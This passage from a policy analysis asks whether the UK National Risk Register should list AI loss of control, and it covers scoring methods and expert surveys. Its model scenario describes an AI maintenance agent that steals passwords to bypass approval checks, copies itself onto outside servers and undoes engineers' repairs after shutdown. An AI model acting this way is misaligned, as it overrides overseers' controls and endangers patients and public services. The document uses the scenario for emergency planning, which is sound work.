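The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank that works on extreme risks, made an early version of the argument in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023). It objected that AI was missing from the acute risks, even though the government accepted that AI's effects were both chronic and acute, and it gave accidents, cyber attacks and misinformation as examples of acute effects. According to Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, CLTR's September 2025 report on the UK's preparedness for AI security incidents warned that the risk of major incidents grows as AI becomes more powerful and more widely used.

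CLTR's 2023 examples are not a strong reason for a separate entry today, because the register has many entries for cyber attacks and accidents and since July 2026 has also covered interference in democratic processes, including damage to online information. Loss of control is a better candidate. In February 2026, the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked specifically for loss-of-control scenarios instead of a general entry on AI.

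The first argument for such an entry is that the risk has a different cause. In the 2025 register, the government says it adds another scenario for a risk when the scenario would have "substantially different impacts or require significantly different planning". It seems to follow similar reasoning when it separates risks by cause. The 2026 register, for example, covers both a failure of water infrastructure and a cyber attack on it. Homes may lose water in either case, but after an attack somebody also has to remove the intruder. In a loss of control, there may be no human attacker to arrest or deter, and the AI system might continue to cause damage while engineers restore services.

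The second argument is about speed. CLTR asked the government to assess the "velocity" of each risk, along with its likelihood. Forecasters can often see a storm coming days ahead, but an AI system could act across many networks before officials had agreed on what was happening. Officials would therefore need to know in advance who could order a company to shut a system down and whom to call there. Other cyber incidents are fast too, so this argument is less specific to AI than the one about cause.

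The third argument is that countering an AI system is a different job from handling a power cut it has caused. Responders might need to find every copy of the system, cut off its access to computing power or get technical information from its developer. They may be able to adapt some existing cyber capabilities for this.

An acute entry would also give a department a duty to plan. The science department's AI risk register already includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to Jarvis, but he did not say whether anybody has to prepare a response to them. Other ministers have emphasised research. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a question about superintelligent AI by saying that the AI Security Institute's role was to build an evidence base so that the government could understand the security implications. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described a "long-term,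 science-led approach" that covered the possibility of very rapid progress. This research would help with emergency planning, but it does not make anyone responsible for writing a plan.

### The case against, and the replies

Ministers and officials have mostly defended the present system in general terms, without discussing a separate AI entry. They mainly argue that the government already prepares for consequences that different risks share, and the register is meant to provide a "cause-agnostic basis" for those preparations.

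Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July that every crisis is different and that the country needs structures that can adapt quickly (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She preferred to leave preparation to the departments that know each sector rather than create an organisation that would have to be ready for everything.

This is a good argument against writing a plan for every imaginable AI accident. It is weaker for loss of control, because dealing with the consequences may not be enough if the cause is still active. Planning for common consequences also does not rule out separate entries. The government added entries for a cyber attack on data infrastructure and a disruption to data infrastructure in the same edition, although both could take the same services offline.

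At the same hearing, Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, defended the use of existing departments for emergency work. He warned that people would treat resilience as "a separate and distinct task" if the government invented a wholly separate model. Similarly, if one department owned an AI entry, the others might stop asking how AI affects floods, pandemics or power cuts. The bridging rule should prevent this if the government enforces it. Cyber security is also a reassuring example, since the government lists it as a chronic risk that affects others despite having several cyber entries.

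Another objection is that AI scenarios are too speculative. Baroness Lloyd referred to "considerable debate and uncertainty" about whether companies will develop AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities, but added that the government must take the possibility seriously. Officials can't give a reliable probability for an event that has never happened, and a dramatic but poorly supported scenario could draw money and attention away from familiar emergencies.

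However, the government already plans for some events without knowing their exact cause. The 2026 register includes a pandemic caused by "disease X", an unknown pathogen, and gives it a 5 to 25 per cent chance of happening within five years. The comparison with loss of control of AI is imperfect, because there have been many pandemics but no national emergency caused by loss of control.

Loss of control also includes events less severe than a superintelligent system taking over the world. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides it into three degrees, based on how severely people are affected and how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The 2026 test incidents would probably be low on both scales. A planner could base a more serious scenario on them, in which an agent disrupts a public service and takes days to contain, without settling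 the debate about superintelligence.

Researchers in Australia asked 64 experts in AI and governance to assess five AI threats using the UK's method for scoring risks, as they describe in The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). The experts put the chance of a harmful loss of control within five years at 10 to 20 per cent, which would score four out of five for likelihood in the UK register.

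The result shows that experts can use the method on AI, but is weak evidence that their estimate is right. The experts were judging the chance of any loss of control that caused more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in damage, which is a low threshold for a national emergency. In the UK, 9 to 40 deaths scores only two out of five for impact. People who specialise in AI may also be more worried about it than other risk assessors. The experts' highest priority was a different threat, that AI would enable more people to make biological weapons or carry out advanced cyber attacks. The UK register already has entries for both kinds of attack, so this finding supports revising those entries more than adding a new risk.

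The last objection is that the register is already long. It has grown from 38 risks in 2020 to 95 in 2026, although much of that growth came from publishing risks that had been confidential. When the Cabinet Office took chronic risks out of the 2023 edition, it said it wanted to make the register as usable as possible for emergency planners. For each new entry, a department also has to write the scenario, defend it to experts and maintain a plan.

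The government nevertheless added seven entries in July 2026, including disruption to the criminal justice system. A single loss-of-control scenario would increase the number of entries by about 1 per cent. Separate entries for cyber attacks, biological attacks and disinformation involving AI would be harder to justify, because departments would have to maintain two sets of plans for much the same emergencies.

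## Writing and scoring an AI emergency scenario

To give advanced AI its own entry in the register, officials would have to describe one emergency in enough detail to plan for it, then score it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The UK government has published enough of its method for outsiders to try this. Impact is easier to score than likelihood, which depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet and partly on whether officials classify the event as malicious.

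### The two scales

The likelihood score reflects the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period, which is two years for malicious risks and five for all others. The impact score reflects how much harm the scenario would do. Officials set the two scores separately, so a row in this table does not link a particular chance to a particular number of deaths.

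| Score | Chance within the period | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step up the likelihood scale represents a chance roughly five times as high. The top band starts at only 25 per cent because, as the UK Government explains in the 2025 register, everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely. A department that put the chance of an AI emergency at 30 per cent would therefore give it the same score as one that thought it almost certain.

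UK officials score seven kinds of impact from 0 to 5: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. In its 2026 guide, the UK Government describes the overall score as "driven by the most severe consequences". An AI emergency that killed few people but stopped hospitals or payments could therefore still score highly.

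The 2025 register has no thresholds for lost services, but the 2020 edition did, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reproduces them. In the 2020 edition, the fourth of five impact levels included a lack of health and care services for 20 per cent of the population for seven days. For the fifth level, the figures were 40 per cent and 30 days. The government may have changed these figures since, but they are a reasonable guide for an outsider.

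Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis, and the likelihood of attacks from intent, capability and vulnerability. Neither method suits loss of control very well, because there is little data on it and no agreed way to assess the "intent" of an AI system.

### The same risk over two years and over five

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI emergency has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any one year. The chance of at least one in *n* years is then 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ. The same annual risk therefore scores 3 when assessed over two years (4.0 per cent) and 4 when assessed over five years (9.6 per cent).

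Officials could reasonably put an incident involving an autonomous system in either category. If a criminal releases an AI agent that then chooses its own targets, they would probably treat the event as malicious and assess its likelihood over two years. If a supplier's agent does the same damage during a maintenance job, there is no attacker, and the five-year period seems to apply. Two departments that agree on the yearly risk but choose different categories could therefore publish different scores. This happens for any constant yearly risk between about 1.0 and 2.5 per cent, and for other ranges higher and lower on the scale.

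The government uses the shorter period for malicious risks because these "can change much more quickly", according to the 2026 guide. The same reasoning applies to AI, whether or not anybody means harm. But moving loss of control to a two-year period would tend to lower its score, which people who worry about fast progress may not want. Assessors could avoid this problem by estimating the risk for each year separately and calculating the scores for both periods from those estimates.

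Yearly estimates would also help because the risk from AI may change over time. The next table compares the first example with a risk that starts at 0.5 per cent a year and either stays there or doubles annually.

| Illustrative yearly risk | Over two years | Score | Over five years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 4.0% | 3 | 9.6% | 4 |
| 0.5% every year | Just under 1.0% | 2 | 2.5% | 3 |
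| 0.5% in the first year, doubling annually | 1.5% | 3 | 14.7% | 4 |

In the doubling case, the yearly risks are 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 per cent. About half of the 14.7 per cent comes from the fifth year, which assessors know least about. The doubling is only an assumption. AI capabilities have grown quickly, but the risk of an emergency could grow more slowly if safeguards improve, or faster if organisations give AI systems more access. A department that assumed a constant risk would also be making a forecast, which might be a poor one for AI.

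### How severe a loss of control to plan for

People use "loss of control" for events of very different scale, so a scenario writer has to specify the scale before anyone can estimate the likelihood. Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines three degrees of loss of control, based on where 12 scenarios from the literature fall on axes for severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). It uses economic impact as a rough proxy for both.

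| Degree | Meaning | What it would mean for the UK register |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain, below the economic threshold US agencies use for national-level events | Mostly too small to list |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | Suitable for a reasonable worst-case scenario |
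| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | Scores 5, the same as an event that kills 1,001 people |

Bounded loss of control is the most useful degree for emergency planners to consider. A deviation does not need a national response, and after a strict loss of control there would be nobody to carry out the recovery plan. The government has strong reason to try to prevent a strict loss of control, but the register's impact scale can't show how much worse it would be. The register also has no separate score for persistence. Officials consider duration when they score each kind of impact, but for AI, the difficulty of stopping the harm may be the main thing responders need to know.

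Stix and colleagues offer these boundaries as rough guides and do not estimate how likely any scenario is. They also show that existing definitions differ widely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily treat a loss of control as irreversible, while the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition involves no clear path to regaining control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broad enough to cover a system that operates beyond its intended scope. Some of the 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests might count under the bill but not under the report's definition. Two experts who agree on the facts could therefore give very different probabilities if they use different definitions.

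Their advice on prevention is also useful for writing scenarios. They think researchers understand too little about the capabilities and tendencies of AI systems to rely on that knowledge, so they recommend looking at the circumstances in which people use a system: what its job is, where it works, what it can reach and what somebody has authorised it to do. A department can establish these facts about a real agent even if it cannot predict the agent's behaviour.

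### A model entry

The following illustrative entry uses the register's format. All its quantities are invented, but they are meant to be consistent with one another and with the published scales.

#### Background: an AI agent in public services

IT suppliers can use AI agents to maintain software for many customers at once, which requires broad access to customers' systems. During tests in 2026, AI models from several companies entered outside systems without authorisation. No such event has yet caused a national emergency in the UK.

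#### Scenario

A supplier uses an AI agent to install security updates for 130 public bodies, including 50 NHS trusts and 60 councils. The agent has administrator rights on their systems and a deadline to meet. The supplier's approval checks slow it down, so it copies staff passwords to bypass them. It also installs copies of itself on customers' servers and on rented cloud computers to finish the work sooner.

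On a Monday in January, hospital staff notice that test results are missing or attached to the wrong patients. The supplier shuts down the agent by midday, but its copies keep running and reverse the engineers' repairs because they register the repairs as faults. Hospitals disconnect the affected systems and go back to paper.

For seven days, a fifth of the UK population cannot get normal health and care services. Responders find the last known copy after 12 days, and staff need ten weeks to check and restore the records. About 60 people die because of delayed treatment or wrong information, and another 300 suffer serious harm. Councils pay 400,000 households late. The total cost is £1.5 billion.

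#### Likelihood and impact

The provisional likelihood score is 3, meaning a 1 to 5 per cent chance within five years. The uncertainty range is 2 to 4, and confidence is low. The impact score is 4, or "significant".

| Kind of impact | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 3 | 60 deaths and 300 other casualties |
| Essential services | 4 | A fifth of the population without normal health and care services for seven days |
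| Economy | 4 | £1.5 billion |
| Behaviour | 3 | Hundreds of thousands of people feel unsafe and put off seeking care |
| Security | 2 | The response takes police and cyber specialists away from other cases |
| International relations | 1 | Some copies run on computers abroad, and the UK needs other governments' help |
| Environment | 0 | No significant damage |

#### Variations

A criminal could set up the agent deliberately, which would make the risk malicious and shorten the assessment period to two years. The errors could also be small enough to go unnoticed for months, in which case the backups would contain them too. In a more severe version, several suppliers use the same AI model and the problem appears in hospitals, banks and energy companies in the same week.

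#### Response capability requirements

Responders would need the authority to order a disconnection, specialists who can trace copies across many organisations, and a contact at the AI developer who can explain how the system behaves. Hospitals would need ways to work safely without their usual records.

#### Recovery

The supplier and its customers would have to agree when it was safe to reconnect. Clinical staff would check records for errors missed during the emergency, and some patients would need new tests.

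### How well founded the entry would be

Some of these quantities would be much easier to defend before an expert panel than others. Officials could base the effects on health services on earlier outages and cyber attacks, because a hospital that loses its records faces many of the same problems whatever the cause. The 2026 test incidents give some support to the idea that an agent might exceed its authority, but much less to the number of copies or the 12 days it takes to find them. A panel should probably spend most of its time on those last two assumptions, since the damage depends heavily on them.

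Even so, the impact score is fairly robust. Costs of £1 billion and £9 billion would both fall within the government's band for "billions". To reach a 5 for essential services on the 2020 scale, the loss of care would have to affect twice as many people and last more than four times as long. The government also counts only deaths "directly attributable" to an incident, so officials might exclude half the deaths in the scenario because delayed treatment was only one of several causes. The remaining deaths alone would then score a 2, but the 300 other casualties would keep the human welfare score at 3, and the overall score would still be 4.

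The likelihood score has no such support. Infosecurity Magazine reported a wide likelihood range for digital outages, which is a precedent for publishing a very uncertain estimate instead of leaving a risk out. But an assessor still has to choose the range's central point.

### The Australian expert study

The *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, a survey of 64 experts published in August 2025, is the closest anyone has come to publicly scoring AI risks with the UK method. Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors led the work. The experts came from universities, law firms and AI laboratories, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), and their fields included AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law.

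Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, describes the design. For each of five threats, the experts judged whether existing government measures were adequate. They then estimated the chance that, within five years, the threat would cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia, meaning more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in costs. Finally, they judged how severe the harm could be if it happened.

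Two of the five threats come from AI agents. An "unreliable" agent tries to do what the user wants and fails, for example by inventing the results of a security check. An "unauthorised" agent competently does something the user did not want, such as breaking into a database to complete market research. The other three are misuse of open-weight models (which anybody can download and alter), access to dangerous capabilities such as help with making weapons, and loss of control.

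| Threat | Median chance of moderate or greater harm in five years | Experts who put the chance at 55% or more | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200m in costs | Experts who expected over 1,000 deaths or A$20bn in costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | "Likely or probable" | 71% | 48% | Not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | "Realistic probability" (implied) | 47% | 43% | 9% |
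| Open-weight misuse | "Likely or probable" | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 40–50% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 10–20% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

On the scale that UK intelligence analysts use, "likely or probable" means 55 to 75 per cent and "realistic probability" means 40 to 50 per cent. Every threat except loss of control would therefore score 5 for likelihood in the UK register, a score given to fewer than ten of the risks on the 2026 matrix. Between 78 and 93 per cent of the experts, depending on the threat, thought current measures were inadequate, and the share was highest for loss of control.

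#### Converting the results to UK scores

The study's labels differ from the register's. Good Ancestors called 9 to 40 deaths "moderate", 41 to 200 "significant" and 201 to 1,000 "severe". The UK government calls the same ranges "limited", "moderate" and "significant". A reader who compared only the labels would overstate most of the Australian results by one point on the UK impact scale. The top category, over 1,000 deaths, is the same in both.

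The experts also estimated likelihood over five years for every threat, but the UK would treat an attack made possible by dangerous AI capabilities as malicious and assess its likelihood over two. If the yearly risk is constant, a 40 to 50 per cent chance over five years equals about 18 to 24 per cent over two, which lowers the likelihood score from 5 to 4. For loss of control, the same conversion turns 10 to 20 per cent into roughly 4 to 9 per cent, which could score either 3 or 4.

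A more serious problem is that the likelihood and severity results do not describe the same event. The 10 to 20 per cent likelihood is for any loss of control that does at least moderate harm. The median answer on severity was over 1,000 deaths, over 2,000 casualties or over A$20 billion in costs. In The Strategist, the researchers combined the two results and described loss of control as comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. But they had not asked for the chance of an event that severe, which must be lower than the chance of one that does at least moderate harm, unless every such event would be that severe.

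If officials accepted the Australian estimate for the UK, the score in the model entry would depend on the proportion of these events that would be as bad as the scenario. If half were that bad, the scenario's likelihood would be 5 to 10 per cent, and it would score 4. If one in ten were, the likelihood would be 1 to 2 per cent and the score would be 3. If only one in forty were, the likelihood would be 0.25 to 0.5 per cent and the score would be 2. Nobody has data on this proportion, so the entry gives a range of 2 to 4.

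The choice of category also affects the likelihood score. The agent in the model entry competently exceeds its authority, so an Australian expert might have classified it as an unauthorised agent until its copies began to spread, and as a loss of control after that. The median likelihood for unauthorised agents was at least twice as high as for loss of control.

#### What the experts disagreed about

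A median can hide wide disagreement. For loss of control, at least half of the experts put the chance of moderate harm at 20 per cent or less, but 18 per cent put it at 55 per cent or more. Their views on severity were even further apart. While 54 per cent chose the catastrophic category, about a quarter expected fewer than 41 deaths and less than A$200 million in costs. The experts may have disagreed about the same event or imagined different ones, since the definition covered self-replication, self-improving AI systems and systems that escape containment. A UK panel could reduce disagreement caused by imagining different events if it gave every expert the same detailed scenario.

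It is also unclear whether the severity figures refer to one event or to a year of smaller ones. Australians for AI Safety described the expected deaths from dangerous capabilities as "per year" and presented the worst estimates as outcomes without effective regulation. The UK method scores a single scenario. The distinction matters most for unreliable agents, which could cause many small losses without causing a national emergency.

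Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act, and the survey partly tested whether existing laws were good enough. This is a reason to be cautious about how the experts were chosen and the results presented, but it does not make the estimates wrong. The study is good evidence that many specialists take these risks seriously, but much weaker evidence for any particular UK score.

#### A more detailed survey in 2026

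A later international study addressed one of these problems by having experts estimate the chance of harm at five levels, from minor to catastrophic (University of Queensland, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The results are closer to what the register needs because each probability applies to a stated level of harm.

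In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current trends continued. The number fell to five if practical measures were taken to reduce the risks.

A UK department could not copy these figures into the register, because they cover harm worldwide. The definition of a catastrophe also mixes very different outcomes: more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The first two thresholds work out at US$100,000 per death. In the UK scale, the top score starts at 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, which is at least £10 million per death. Relative to deaths, the financial threshold in the Delphi study is therefore around a hundred times lower. Some of the experts may have had expensive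 disasters in mind rather than mass deaths.

### Scoring events that have never happened

In January 2021, before AI appeared in the register, the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 NSRA. The Academy studied 17 examples of risk assessment from industry and elsewhere and made 13 recommendations. Several of its criticisms apply particularly well to AI, though AI was not the subject of the review.

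The Royal Academy of Engineering found that likelihood was especially hard to estimate for malicious threats and for events that had never occurred. Officials can count past floods, but a few years without an AI emergency are little help in estimating how likely one is. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the chance of three years without an emergency would be 94 per cent. If it were 10 per cent a year, the chance would still be 73 per cent. The lack of an emergency so far is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure.

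Near misses could provide better evidence. The Academy recommended collecting data on them and reviewing the related risks whenever one occurred. For AI, assessors would need to know how many break-ins occurred during tests, how many tests the companies ran, what access the models had and which safeguards were switched off. They could then estimate how often an agent exceeds its authority, which is the first step in the model scenario, even if the later steps remained guesswork.

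#### The limits of a single scenario

The Academy also warned against relying too much on one reasonable worst-case scenario, because different versions of a risk can need different responses and a single version can hide the total risk. Suppose five independent routes to an AI emergency each have a 0.8 per cent chance of happening over five years. Each scores 2, but the chance of at least one happening is 3.9 per cent, which scores 3. A department that wrote up only the most convincing route would understate the risk.

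The Academy thought officials should question their usual assumption that a plan for the worst version of an emergency would also work for milder ones. In the model entry, hospitals notice the problem on the first day and switch to paper. If the agent had instead introduced rare errors over six months, fewer people might be harmed, but the hospitals would not know when to stop trusting their records, and a plan written for the first case would be little help. The Academy recommended using several plausible scenarios for each risk alongside the worst case.

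#### Preparedness in place of likelihood

The Academy's most radical suggestion was to plot impact against preparedness. Officials would write several scenarios for a risk, identify its common and specific consequences, and then assess how ready they were for each one. High-impact risks that the country was badly prepared for would get attention first. Likelihood would be secondary, though it would still matter for frequent events with good data. The Academy tried the approach on a flooding scenario with a group that included people from Defra and the Environment Agency.

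This is attractive for AI because nobody can measure the yearly chance of the model scenario, but an NHS trust can find out how long it could work safely on paper, and a supplier can find out how quickly it could cut off an agent's access. However, any imaginable catastrophe with a chance above zero could qualify. Officials with limited money would still need some view of likelihood to choose between preparing for a rogue AI agent and preparing for a second pandemic. The Academy's answer was to look for "least-regrets" decisions, which remain reasonable however the future turns out. Specialist tools for tracing copies of an AI system might not pass that test, but better offline procedures for hospitals easily would, since they would also help in a cyber attack or a power cut.

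In its response to a House of Lords committee, the UK government confirmed that it had considered the Academy's "semi-independent" review, and it defended using a single, consistent method for malicious and non-malicious risks. It kept the matrix of likelihood against impact, which still appears in the 2026 guide. But the Academy reported that the government had implemented many of its recommendations in the 2021/22 assessment. When ministers later responded to the first report of the Covid-19 Inquiry, Paul Taylor, an Academy trustee, welcomed the government's progress.

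#### How often to reassess

The Academy said that short assessment periods can discourage investment in measures that take years to build, while long ones can make it unclear who should act. It recommended reviewing each risk at intervals that suit it, since cyber risks change much faster than flood risks. The government now updates the NSRA on a rolling basis, so the timetable would allow a department to revise an AI scenario twice in a year. The department would need to decide in advance what should prompt a revision, such as a serious near miss or a new model that can work unsupervised for much longer.

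Specialist bodies can also use the method to assess a group of related risks without waiting for the register. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) applies techniques from the NSRA to infectious diseases, environmental hazards and other threats to health over five years. A similar assessment for AI could compare several scenarios on the same scales and show which, if any, deserve an entry in the national register.

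#### The method changes due from 2027

The government is reviewing the NSRA method again. The Cabinet Office says the review is meant to incorporate new guidance on vulnerable people, make sure the analysis is robust and consider multiple scenarios for each risk. Officials will start to apply its lessons in 2027.

Multiple scenarios would probably improve the assessment of AI more than that of most other risks. Officials already use them for some risks, such as flooding, which has separate coastal, river and surface water scenarios. For AI, they could separately score the likelihood and impact of an agent that spreads through public services, an unnoticed corruption of records, and a fault in a model that several sectors share. They would then not have to choose one event to represent all the others. The published aims do not mention the difficulty of scoring events without precedent, though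 a review of analytical robustness could cover it.

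## Turning a scenario into planning assumptions and capabilities

The government uses its scenarios to set the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which are the quantities that plans should be able to meet. It then checks whether the country's response capabilities could meet them. Judging by the digital and cyber entries in the 2026 register, this process covers many of the effects an AI emergency could have, such as lost communications. It probably does much less to prepare anyone to find and stop the AI system responsible.

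### From scenarios to quantities

The UK Government shares the planning assumptions only with officials and local planners, but its public scenarios give an idea of the numbers involved. In its guide to the 2026 register, it assumes that a disease X pandemic would cause symptoms in up to half the population and put extra pressure on health and social care for several years. A hospital's backup power has to last just as long whether a flood or a storm cuts off the electricity, so officials can take the most demanding plausible figure for each effect from across the scenarios.

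A new AI entry might change few of these figures. In the model scenario from the previous section, a fifth of the population could not get normal health and care services for seven days. A pandemic would strain those services for much longer, so the assumption about health care would probably stay the same. Staff also needed ten weeks to check and restore patient records, but the 2026 entry for a cyber attack on data infrastructure already allows for years of work to restore information, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The exception is the 12 days responders spent looking for copies of the AI agent, because published accounts of the 2026 digital entries include no comparable figure.

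A department that added the scenario would therefore have to write some new assumptions. These might cover how many organisations could need tracing specialists at once, or how long staff might have to work without knowing which records were correct.

AI could also increase the quantities in existing planning assumptions without having a scenario of its own. In its November 2026 report, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee quotes the Director of MI5, the domestic security service, who used the word "supercharging" for AI's effect on several threats, including cyber attacks and efforts to make biological weapons. If AI allowed attackers to disrupt five water companies in one week, each attack would look familiar, but the country would need far more water tankers and engineers than for a single attack. Departments now have to show how AI affects the risks they own, which should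 reveal such changes. This will improve preparation only if officials then revise the planning assumptions as well as the scenarios.

### How the government checks its capabilities

The National Capabilities Assessment compares 23 response capabilities with the planning assumptions. The Government Office for Science supported the red team that looked for weaknesses in the 2026 round and challenged its conclusions. The Cabinet Office reported in July that the government was "actively addressing the systemic findings". It did not publish those findings, the results for each capability or a list of the 23 capabilities.

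This approach can miss capabilities that a new kind of risk requires. Assessors compare capabilities with the planning assumptions, so if no assumption requires anybody to trace a runaway AI system, the government could do well on all 23 capabilities and still be unable to trace one. A good red team might notice the gap if its job included questioning the assumptions as well as the scores. The Cabinet Office did not say whether the team's job included this.

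The government has also promised a series of independent panels, with technical experts from outside government, to examine its plans for whole-system emergencies. It ran a pilot in December 2025. The panels will cover the highest-impact crises, so they would probably consider loss of control only if the classified assessment included a very severe version of it.

### The common-consequences doctrine and the 2026 entries

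In the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office said the government develops generic capabilities to deal with common consequences "regardless of the risk that caused them". The examples in the 2026 guide are national stockpiles and expert response teams.

One way to test this doctrine on AI is to identify which listed emergencies an AI incident could resemble and what else responders would need. The table below draws on the UK Government's guide and Infosecurity Magazine's account of the entries.

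| 2026 entry | What the scenario assumes | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital resilience failure | Communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting shut down, and many smartphones and smart devices fail | 5–25% in five years | Significant |
| National disruption to data infrastructure | An accident or system failure substantially disrupts essential services, businesses and individuals | 5–25% in five years | Significant |
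| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | A sophisticated attack on one or more UK colocation data centres, where many organisations rent space for their servers; attackers steal data, and recovery takes days to weeks | 5–25% in two years | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Destructive malware stops a water company from seeing or controlling its systems; recovery takes several months | 5–25% in two years | Moderate |
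| Cyber attack on police systems | Police lose access to important information, and investigations are at risk; the worst effects last several days and some disruption lasts months | 5–25% in two years | Moderate |
| National power outage | Everyone without a backup generator loses power with no warning, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications quickly fail | Low | Catastrophic |

The UK Government also included the loss of all fixed and mobile communications as a separate risk in its 2023 register. Communications fail in the digital resilience and power outage scenarios as well, so planners have several reasons to prepare for their loss. The Cabinet Office reports that the government is upgrading its Resilient Voice System, a backup telephone network for emergencies, at 47 sites. It expects to upgrade five more by the end of March 2027.

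The doctrine works well for water. The government rates the impact of a cyber attack on a water company as "moderate", but in 2026 it raised its rating for a general water infrastructure failure to "catastrophic" because new analysis showed much larger effects on essential services. A failure that affected hundreds of thousands of customers or lasted for weeks could overwhelm the usual response, and officials might consider moving people to areas with water. A plan that could cope with this would also help people who lost their water because of an AI agent, so a separate AI scenario would add little to the planning for tankers, bottled water or evacuation.

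### What the existing entries leave out

The common-consequences approach works less well for dealing with the AI system itself. The next table is inferred from the published scenarios, and departments may have unpublished plans that go further.

| What responders would need to do | What the existing entries would cover | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Find and halt a running system | Removing intruders and malware from an organisation's network | Tracing an AI system that copies itself to other organisations or reverses repairs |
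| Get help from developers and cloud providers | Working with the supplier of a failed service or the owner of an attacked data centre | Getting urgent technical help from an AI developer that has no contract with the victims, or from providers abroad |
| Work when digital tools cannot be trusted | Using paper, backup communications and manual controls after systems stop | Deciding when to stop using a system that still runs but gives wrong answers |
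| Handle simultaneous failures across sectors | A sudden outage that affects transport, finance and emergency services together | Failures that appear in different sectors over several weeks and change as people respond |

#### Halting the system without causing another outage

Cyber specialists already have some of the skills needed to trace an AI agent, because ordinary malware can copy itself too. An AI agent could be harder to find if it used valid passwords, because its activity would look like normal work. It might also try another method when engineers blocked the first.

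Stopping the agent could do serious damage if it was running on a large cloud service. According to CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns*, an analysis by the Cyber Monitoring Centre and Parametrix found that more than 60 per cent of UK businesses, and over 80 per cent of FTSE 100 companies, rely on the cloud for critical operations. The analysis estimated that a 24-hour outage at Amazon's Dublin cloud region would cost UK organisations about £1 billion in direct revenue, and one at its Northern Virginia region would cost them £650 million.

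These figures exclude wider effects on supply chains. Even so, £1 billion is enough for a "significant" economic impact on the register's scale. If officials persuaded a provider to shut down a whole region for a day to stop an AI agent, they could therefore cause a national emergency themselves. Closing only the accounts the agent was using would be much better. Cloud providers would need to be able to identify those accounts quickly, and a planning assumption could set a time limit.

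#### Getting help from companies abroad

Dublin and Northern Virginia are also outside the UK, whereas the scenario for a cyber attack on data infrastructure concerns data centres inside it. The wider digital failure entries may cover problems that start abroad, but restoring a service is different from getting a foreign company to investigate one customer's AI agent. The company might be dealing with requests from several governments at once. *When digital systems fail* (2026), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, warns that digital risks increasingly cross sectors, institutions and borders.

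The House of Lords committee found that businesses "sit on the fringes" of emergency planning in general and recommended making them part of the system. Its report also highlights vulnerabilities in cloud services, according to DIGIT's *Are We Unprepared For Major Cyber Disruption?* (2026). For AI, a sensible start would be to agree in advance which technical staff at each major developer and cloud provider would answer an emergency call, and what information they could share.

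Berry, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked the government in April to give Parliament and the public its analysis of several chronic technology risks, including AI and the dominance of global technology companies. If that analysis estimated how many essential services depend on the same few companies, it would help planners decide which contacts to arrange first.

#### Working with systems that give wrong answers

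Most digital scenarios assume that a system stops or that an attacker takes control of it, so staff know they have a problem. If an AI system made rare errors instead, hospital staff might not notice them, and so might not switch to working on paper even if they had an excellent plan for it.

The 2026 entry on police systems comes closest to describing people who keep using false information because they believe it. An attack could compromise investigations and prosecutions, so police might have to work out which evidence they could still rely on. The water scenario also includes operators who can't see what their equipment is doing. Neither scenario, as published, includes people who trust false information and keep using it. To plan for that, officials would need an assumption about how long errors could go unnoticed, and organisations would need independent ways to check their most important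 records.

An AI incident could also make emergency planners' own tools unreliable. The Cabinet Office has been introducing the Risk and Insights Navigator, a digital version of the NSRA that helps officials identify the effects of simultaneous risks. Emergency services share lessons through another online platform, ResilienceDirect. Both should be useful in most emergencies, but planners would also need offline copies of essential plans and contact details.

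#### Failures in several sectors

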